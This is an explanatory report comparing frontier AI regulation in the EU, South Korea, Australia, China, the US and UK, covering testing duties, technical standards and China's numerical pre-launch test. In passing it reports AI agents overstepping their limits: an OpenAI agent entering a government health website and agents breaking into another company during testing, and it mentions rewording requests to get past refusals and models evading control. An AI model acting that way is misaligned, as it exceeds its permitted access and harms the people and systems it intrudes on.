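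These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act does not require a company to wait for the result before releasing its model.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry, but Article 32 contains duties for the most powerful systems. The government's Enforcement Decree sets the compute threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Under the decree, a system is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

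A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Article 32 doesn't expressly require external evaluators, a published framework or protection of the model weights.

The minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that breaches these safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys such an order. The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least a year, so it will not impose any fines before January 2027.

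The Korean Act's duties are binding, but a $20,000 fine is negligible to a company that can afford 10^26 operations. The Act probably depends more on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government and on the reports the minister receives.

### Australia

Australia has changed course twice in a year. The government shelved ten mandatory guardrails for AI in December 2025, according to *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025). In July 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Prime Minister Albanese and two of his ministers, Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of national AI standards. The Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the new AI office in that plan would have no statutory powers, SBS reported.

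The plan of 10 November 2026 goes further. The government announced it together with the results of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
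- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would provide the technical expertise. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the Institute would carry out the independent assessments itself. If the final law keeps this arrangement, Australia will rely less on companies' own tests than the EU does, because government evaluation would be routine, whereas in the EU it happens only if the AI Office decides to open an evaluation.

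But the government hasn't published a bill, a compute threshold or specific penalties. It expects to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027. It hasn't defined a "serious risk", a notifiable incident or "rapidly". It has announced that there will be penalties, but not whether the regulator could take a model off the market.

The review also contained proposals that neither the EU nor the American states have adopted. It recommended that agencies consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a company criminally liable if its model caused harm that it hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. It also suggested exploring limits on how the authorities may use information that a company volunteers about an incident. Piper Alderman notes that the government accepted this recommendation but left such limits out of its main announcement. A company facing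 criminal liability would have a strong reason not to report a near miss, so the limits would have to be generous to encourage reporting.

### Cost, vagueness and self-assessment

Critics on the right argue that these rules will drive companies away. Angus Taylor, Australia's opposition leader, said the office announced in July would create "more bureaucracy" and slow the country's adoption of AI. Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* quotes Albanese, who shares part of this worry, as saying that a government trying to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" might lose investment altogether.

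To follow the Code, a provider needs evaluators, security staff, outside testers and several weeks before each major release. Samwald and colleagues argue that the effort should be proportionate to the risk, that providers can share testing methods and needn't repeat assessments that still apply, and that smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. The safety chapter also applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The added cost is probably small compared with their training costs, but it could be a real burden for a new company with one large model and few staff, so the drafters' exemptions have to cover that case.

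The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Providers must make risk "acceptable", use "appropriate" measures and keep up with the "state of the art", and two honest companies could interpret these terms very differently. Governor Hochul objected to New York's original bill on similar grounds. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the Act. The drafters answer that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and ask readers to interpret each measure by its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

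That answer is reasonable for a voluntary code, but less so when a company may be fined hundreds of millions of euros. Vague wording can also weaken the regulator. The Commission needs serious and substantiated evidence of a systemic risk before it can demand mitigation, and it may have to persuade a court that the company's own judgement was negligent. The company knows its model far better than the Commission does, so an unclear rule will often favour the company. Harmonised standards are supposed to make the rules precise.

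The Act also leaves most testing to the provider. As CSIS points out, it doesn't require third-party evaluation. Companies that sign the Code commit to using external evaluators, with the exceptions already described. In the invented example, the company wrote the laboratory test, set the danger threshold at 50%, chose the outside testers and judged the final risk acceptable. Bengio helped to draft this process, and his warning about companies grading their own homework applies to much of it.

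Supporters can reply that a company behaves differently when a regulator reads its unredacted report and may repeat its tests. This is a good reply if the regulator has staff who can do that work. Two leading members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the Code as a "necessary first layer of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. In Information Age, Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked his own government where its plan included the people who would test the models, and how anyone would know that they could do the job.

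## Technical standards as the route to compliance

In most regulated industries, expert committees turn vague legal requirements into detailed technical standards, and European legislators expected committees to do the same for AI. On this view, parliaments should decide how safe a product must be, and engineers should work out how to measure and achieve that.

### The model: machinery and medical devices

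Since 1985, EU legislation has set "essential requirements", for instance that a machine must not trap its operator's hand, and standards have supplied details such as the width of the gap in a guard. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) notes that following these standards can simplify compliance and support CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law.

Medical device regulation works similarly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) updated the list of harmonised standards for devices that include small-bore connectors, the fittings on medical tubes. A standard gives dimensions that stop a nurse from attaching a feeding tube to an intravenous drip by mistake. An inspector can check those dimensions with a gauge, so the manufacturer doesn't have to persuade an official that the connector is "safe".

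Supporters of technical standards for AI want every developer to measure accuracy in the same way, so that a hospital could compare two products, an outside assessor could certify them, and a company could prove compliance once and sell in all 27 EU member states. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". Outside the EU, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) offers British companies the same text as a way to prepare for the European market.

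### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as a high-risk AI system, meaning it could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that sells such software must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and run a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, checking and correcting the product.

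The Commission starts the process by sending a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act it chose the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. They had set up a Joint Technical Committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. More than 300 of these experts, from 24 countries, attended a meeting in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

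The European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 and explain the law to the experts, but they have no vote and don't write the text. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. Once the committee has finished, the Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirement, whether others could reproduce its tests, and whether its wording allows arbitrary choices. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

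The presumption of compliance applies only from that point. If an inspector then doubts that a company following the standard has complied, the inspector must show what is wrong. A company may use other methods, but it must then prove that they are good enough. The European Commission's request limits the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so following a quality management standard creates no presumption that the software is accurate. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

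Before selling its software, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The provider of a recruitment tool does this itself. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment that the device already needs. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor called a notified body, but a provider that has applied the harmonised standards can choose to do the check itself. A harmonised standard can therefore replace an outside check as well as guide one, which gives the committee that wrote it considerable influence.

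### Late standards, later duties

The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. JTC 21 is now preparing a guide to how the standards relate to one another, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says that following the guide will not give a presumption of conformity.

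In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". The law firm CMS reports that they cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that these changes could undermine consensus. A month later, in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the trade unions' delegation described the drafts as "at varying stages of maturity".

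Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had completed the process by October 2026. It went to public enquiry in October 2025, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The standard supports only one article of the Act, and that article won't apply until December 2027, so CEN-CENELEC overstated its effect when it announced in July that the standard "changes everything". Others, including those on risk management, logging and cybersecurity, were still in development.

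These delays led legislators to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons.

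The recruitment company could have complied without the standards, but it would have had to devise its own proof for every requirement and perhaps redo the work a year later if the committee chose another method. Legislators spared companies that expense by delaying the requirements, so job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against faulty software.

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. It adds that a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption rewards early launches, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

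The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself as a fallback. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning any but might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### What a certificate proves

AI standards cover different things, so a certificate for one can mean something very different from a certificate for another.

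ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that this system exists and that staff use it. The certificate is evidence that the organisation is orderly, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe, because the certifier doesn't test models.

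The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's quality management requirement. It found "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. If recruitment software rejects older applicants and nobody notices, it might harm thousands of people while posing little risk to its maker's objectives. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 as a separate standard. BSI says companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can map the Act's obligations onto their existing system.

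Test-method standards describe how to run and report a test. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in January 2026 on automated benchmark tests of language models. These documents matter because small choices, such as how many attempts to allow, can greatly change a score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model. A report that follows a common method shows what the testers did, so others can repeat the test and compare results, but the method does not determine what score is too dangerous.

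A security standard lists protective measures. ETSI, the third European standards organisation, based its EN 304 223 on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. The standard covers an AI system from design to disposal, and its measures include keeping an inventory of models and data, controlling access and monitoring for attacks. NIST is developing "control overlays", which select measures from its large catalogue of security controls and adapt them to particular uses of AI, such as software agents. An assessor can confirm that the measures are in place, but a determined attacker may still get past them. Measures to protect model weights have the same problem. EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission hasn't cited it.

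### When the law depends on how good a safeguard is

Two rules in the AI Act that became fully applicable on 2 December 2026 show why regulators want standards. A company's compliance with either rule depends on whether a technical safeguard works well enough.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its artificial origin. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The duty has applied to new systems since August 2026, and older ones had four more months to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

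An image generator might write a note in each file's metadata, the hidden information stored with a picture, but a screenshot doesn't keep that note. Its developer could add an invisible pattern to the pixels, which can survive a screenshot but may not survive heavy editing. To judge whether the marking is "robust", a regulator has to decide which alterations it should survive, and that decision will change as the techniques improve.

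A voluntary code of practice on marking, published in June 2026, provides some of this detail. It exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) from watermarking. Watermarking usually biases a model's choice between likely words so that a detector can recognise the pattern, and a short text contains too few choices for reliable detection. But William Fry notes that the Act has no exception for short texts. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign it must show compliance by other means and may receive more questions.

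The second rule bans "nudification" systems, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A parallel ban covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Systems built for either purpose are illegal. A general-purpose image tool is also illegal if it can be expected to produce such images repeatedly without significant technical modification and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against this. Developing the capability is not an offence in itself.

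Suppose an image editor refuses obvious requests, but testers who reword them succeed in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the result. The recital is more lenient, allowing state-of-the-art measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither sets a numerical threshold. The recital lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. William Fry's lawyers think a provider that relied on its contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

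The maximum fine for breaching the new bans is €35 million or 7% of turnover, the highest in the Act, and a company could incur it because a regulator thought 30 failures in 1,000 attempts were too many. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover these bans. A standard test, with an agreed set of attempts and an acceptable failure rate, would help both companies and regulators. But it would be difficult to run because testers checking whether a model produces abuse images may have to generate illegal ones. The recitals protect such legitimate red teaming only where national law provides a defence.

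Models with published weights raise a further problem, because the provider can't repair copies that other people have downloaded. The recitals say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and they mention open-source releases. The text doesn't settle whether this excuses the provider from repairs it can't make or means that it needed stronger safeguards before publishing.

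### Are committees suited to the job?

A company can follow a quality management standard faithfully and still build a bad product. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, consumer representatives who worked on EN 18286 defend it for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That has some value, because an inspector who finds that nobody reviewed the complaints about a recruitment tool has found a real failing. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources, so the objection may be weaker against the planned standards on accuracy and cybersecurity. But those are unfinished, and the committee completed the standard on procedures first. Measurable requirements for AI are probably much harder to agree on than the dimensions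 of a connector.

The delay is harder to defend, because nearly three and a half years passed between the first request and the first citation, long enough for developers to release several generations of models. The committees have responded by shortening their procedures. Their own members have explained the danger of this: a standard gets its authority from broad agreement, and a small group can draft a text faster than it can secure that agreement. Committees could instead write general standards that don't go out of date. EN 18286 is general and will probably age well, but general wording brings back the vagueness that standards were supposed to remove. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* mentions doubts about whether the process suits fast-moving digital fields at all, along with complaints of secrecy and capture by rich technology companies.

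Those complaints matter because many "technical" choices involve values. If recruitment software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women, an engineer can measure the gap but has no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public can't find out whom the experts represent.

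In its reply, the European Commission argued that writing these standards takes industry expertise and that companies will be their main users. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It added that the EU funds groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmentalists. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI, and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. An association of small businesses leads the group that wrote EN 18286.

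This is a partial answer. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics on whom the experts work for, and the standards organisations' code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. An expert counted as independent could be a consultant to technology companies. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since a company that can pay three engineers to attend every meeting will shape a draft more than a charity whose one expert attends when she can.

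The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission defends its secrecy by arguing that a draft isn't law until it is cited, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. On that reasoning, the public gains its full right to see the rules only after they have been settled, although outsiders can comment once, during the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman evidently wasn't satisfied, and her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November 2026 that she had asked for more openness.

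No harmonised standards exist for frontier models. The Commission's request for standards covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the Commission still hadn't requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to harmonised standards even though the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

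There is a reasonable case for waiting. A standard records what experts already agree on, and they don't yet agree on how to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or would evade its developer's control. If a standard were written now, companies might gain a legal presumption of safety by passing a poor test. But delay leaves the most dangerous models under less precise rules than other AI systems. A company selling recruitment software can already buy a document on how to organise its quality management, while a frontier developer has to work out with the AI Office what counts as a "state of the art" bioweapons test.

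## Security assessment before launch: China

China's national standard for testing chatbots before launch specifies how many questions to ask the model, how many answers to check and what share of them must be acceptable. A company must assess its service before opening it to the public, file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and accept supervision afterwards. The EU and the American states do not require official clearance before release, and their rules for frontier models contain no numerical pass mark.

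Chinese regulators built the pre-launch security assessment mainly to control what AI services tell the public. It deals much less with what a very capable model could help someone do.

### Safety, security and social stability

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", according to CSET's translation notes to the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Regulators also apply the word to information. A leaked home address, a wildly wrong medical answer and a call to overthrow the state are all failures of *anquan*, and one assessment covers all three. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes "information content safety and security" as a particular concern of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the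 2023 regulation behind the assessment system.

The main reason to check a service before launch is the number of people it can reach. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). If a popular chatbot invents a story about a failing bank, officials can correct it only after many people have read it and perhaps acted on it. The Measures therefore single out services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", those that could shape what people believe or move them to act together.

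Chinese institutions present this supervision as helping industry. In its statement on a later policy document, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC spoke of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for developing AI. CAICT, a state research institute, argues in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that the industry can grow sustainably only if safety is built into its development. It also admits that AI systems are becoming harder to test and that defences are still exploratory.

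Some scholars want assessors to look beyond the model. In *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Li, Qi and Fang propose assessing how faithful a system's output is, how far the technology has spread and how much users trust it, and how well the authorities can manage it. They try this out on AI that assists doctors, where one important risk is informal spread, as when doctors start relying on a tool that nobody has formally adopted. A test before launch can't detect that, so their approach also supports supervision after launch.

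### From self-assessment to the public list

The CAC's draft of the Measures would have made every provider of public generative AI apply for a security assessment. The final Article 17 limits this duty to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). The Measures, which took effect in August 2023, don't cover research and development or business tools that the public can't use, and they have no compute threshold. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures.

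A company in China that has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a general chatbot starts with a security assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes this step. The company assesses itself or hires an outside agency. The assessor marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with supporting evidence. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part.

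Failing a requirement doesn't necessarily end the process. The company can show that a different measure works equally well, or explain what it has tried and how it plans to comply. The report must then conclude that the service meets the requirements "partially". TC260's document contains no rule on whether such a service may launch.

The company then files through the local office of the CAC. The standard is meant partly as a reference for the authorities, so local officials can test the chatbot with the same kinds of questions. Neither the 2024 document nor the 2025 standard requires this. When the national office completes the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

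Filing works as an approval, because a company can't open its service to the public without it. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple obtained clearance in July 2026 to offer its AI features on iPhones in China, and that registration for tablets and laptops followed in November. Apple now also takes part in the checking, since developers can submit declarations to it for generative AI apps they distribute in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

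If the Hangzhou company had built its chatbot on another firm's filed model, it would have needed only a simpler registration with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. In September and October, 133 services completed the full filing. ABC Color notes that these figures do not count models or companies.

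The figures are good evidence that a state can require clearance before launch without stopping its AI industry, but weaker evidence that it could assess frontier models for catastrophic risk as quickly. The notice doesn't give the number of rejected applications, and checking a chatbot's answers takes far less expertise than finding out whether a model could help a biologist make a weapon.

After launch, the company must keep enough staff to monitor the service, screen what users type and reassess the model after important updates. A TC260 guide of September 2025 covers incidents, which include serious breaches of "socialist core values" and large data leaks, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of China's AI governance in 2025. Providers should report incidents immediately if they happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could have a bad influence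 on society. The CAC also runs inspection campaigns. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, officials looked for unfiled models and checked how companies handled training data, content controls and labels. In the second, they targeted people who used AI to spread rumours, make pornography or impersonate others.

### The test in numbers

The current test rules are in GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded TC260's 2024 document. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it as a "recommended" standard, but its stated purpose is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble completing the filing.

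The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of others, including health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates all of these at least once a month. It then draws random samples:

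| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
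| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company must also sample each source of training data, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot use that source. This limit and the 90% mark are in the standard's main requirements. The other pass marks, the sample sizes and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix "for reference". In the 2024 document, the sample sizes and pass marks were all ordinary requirements, so the newer text is less strict here.

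If the Hangzhou company's staff judge 900 of 1,000 answers acceptable, the model passes that check with 100 unacceptable answers. The result also has a margin of error. For a random sample from a large bank of questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about two percentage points. A model that scores 90% might really give acceptable answers anywhere from 88% to 92% of the time. One whose true rate is 89%, just below the mark, has about one chance in six of passing the manual check by luck. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for uncertainty of this sort, but the Chinese standard doesn't.

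A more serious weakness is that the test averages results across all risks, with no separate pass mark for each one. If 50 of the company's 2,000 questions concern one risk, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. The model could fail all 25, answer everything else acceptably and score 97.5%. That may be tolerable if the risk is rude remarks about people's home regions, but if it is instructions for making a nerve agent, a single bad answer could be too many.

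The 90% mark is less lax than it first looks. The questions target the listed risks, so ordinary users should see a lower rate of bad answers. The test also applies to the model's output before filtering. The refusal test is stricter because the model may answer only 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

The company still writes its own test questions and the criteria for judging the answers, so it can choose easy questions. It has less freedom than a developer in California, because the Chinese government sets the topics, the minimum numbers of questions and the pass marks. CSET's translators also doubt that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

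### Do the tests measure political acceptability?

The first risks on China's list of security risks are inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and harming the national interest or image. CSET translated the draft of a related standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and writes in its summary that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

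Companies are supposed to keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Privacy, trade secrets and unreliable medical advice have no minimum of their own.

To pass the assessment, a model must discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid it. The questions it is expected to answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse at most 5% of those sampled.

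But the criticism applies to only part of the test. The core-values group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, and most of the 31 risks are in other groups. CSET's translators note in their introduction to the 2024 document that bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement are widely recognised concerns, whereas the guidelines on political and historical questions are specific to China's censored internet. In the state media outlet China Daily, an expert named Hong argues that China's wider AI governance is increasingly in line with international norms, and cites its labelling rules as an example.

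Because the assessment combines political and other risks in one score, a foreign regulator could learn little about a model's safety from knowing that it passed.

### Labels, companions and a clause in national law

Since 1 September 2025, providers in China have had to give AI-generated content both a label that people can notice, such as a watermark on an image, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the technical details. The EU's duty to mark generated content began almost a year later. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies have tested whether they can recognise one another's hidden labels, Mondaq reports. Labels can help people identify a fake video, but they don't stop a user who asks a model for malware and never publishes the output.

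Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions and virtual idols, took effect in July 2026. According to the University of Turku, the CAC's December 2025 draft covered emotional manipulation, the protection of minors and separate consent for using people's conversations. One human-like service was among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October. The rules address a real harm that most frontier laws neglect, but one that affects individual users.

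The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into national law for the first time. Its article on AI supports research and development, and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for detailed rules, but it states priorities and does not itself specify which dangers developers should test for.

Ten government departments issued a more specific trial guideline on ethics review in April 2026. Organisations working on AI must set up ethics committees, and high-risk projects need a further, government-organised review by experts. The University of Turku's examples of such projects are systems that can influence public opinion, affect people's emotions or make autonomous decisions where safety is critical. The 2025 draft applied to research as well as finished products, so this review may take place well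 before a model's launch. A developer building an agent to control a power grid would probably need the expert review, but it is less clear whether a developer whose model had become unusually good at virology would need it.

### Biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control

The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, malware or a model that escapes its developer's control. An assessor could count instructions for growing a pathogen as promoting terrorism, endangering people's health or "other content prohibited by laws", but that would be one bad answer among 1,000. The test doesn't measure how much a model could help a skilled attacker who got past its refusals, which is what the EU's risk tiers are based on.

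The standard's cybersecurity requirements mostly protect the service itself. Companies must audit their code, check the model for hidden backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and separate the systems that train the model from those that run it. The standard doesn't require them to test whether the model can attack other people's computers, and it sets no minimum level of protection for the model weights. A separate rule requires most network operators to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial authorities within four hours, compared with 72 hours in New York. But if a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the filing system wouldn't cover the model.

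TC260 had gone a little further in its 2024 document. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. The omission is evidence against the idea that Chinese regulators are becoming steadily more worried about catastrophe.

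The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best evidence to the contrary. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later, five months after the authorities issued the new standard. Version 2.0 covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, so the committee may simply have decided that these dangers belonged in the framework rather than the standard. It also introduces a method for grading risks and, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, makes technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. The Carnegie Endowment calls version 2.0 a "significant evolution" in the risks covered and adds that the Party's focus on the risks of information content remains "unwavering".

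The Framework is guidance, however, so a developer that ignores it can still file a chatbot and launch it. It shows that officials and their technical advisers take these dangers seriously enough to put them in writing. Adding some of its recommendations to the tests required for filing would be stronger evidence of a change in policy.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a "pivotal moment" for the country's governance of frontier AI but also describes substantial obstacles at home. Chinese institutes have written voluntary frameworks for managing frontier risks, similar in purpose to those of American developers. Neither the 2023 Measures nor the national standard requires companies to adopt one, so Chinese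 developers choose how far to follow them, as American companies did with their own frameworks before SB 53.

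## Testing by agreement: the US federal government, the UK, Japan and Singapore

American and British officials also test frontier models before release, but only when developers let them. Supporters want governments to hire excellent testers and earn access by being useful to developers. They argue that mandatory testing would slow companies down and make them less open with the officials who most need their help. Japan and Singapore take a similar approach to everyday business uses of AI.

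### The case for consent

The White House's main argument is competition. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump credits America's lead in AI to its talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He has also argued that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who has led Trump's AI task force since October, says that "the risk of not being first is high."

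The British government talks more about cooperation. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and making its use safe, and his government says of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Britain has a practical reason for this tone, since the companies it most wants to test are American and could respond to an unwelcome law by keeping their models out of the country.

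Agreements can also make testing more effective than legal mandates do, because testers need things that are hard to define in a statute, such as a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, or an engineer who will explain a strange result. A company can comply fully with the law and still not give testers the help they need. Testing by agreement can also start sooner. The American testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, three months before the EU could first demand access to a model.

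### CAISI and its agreements

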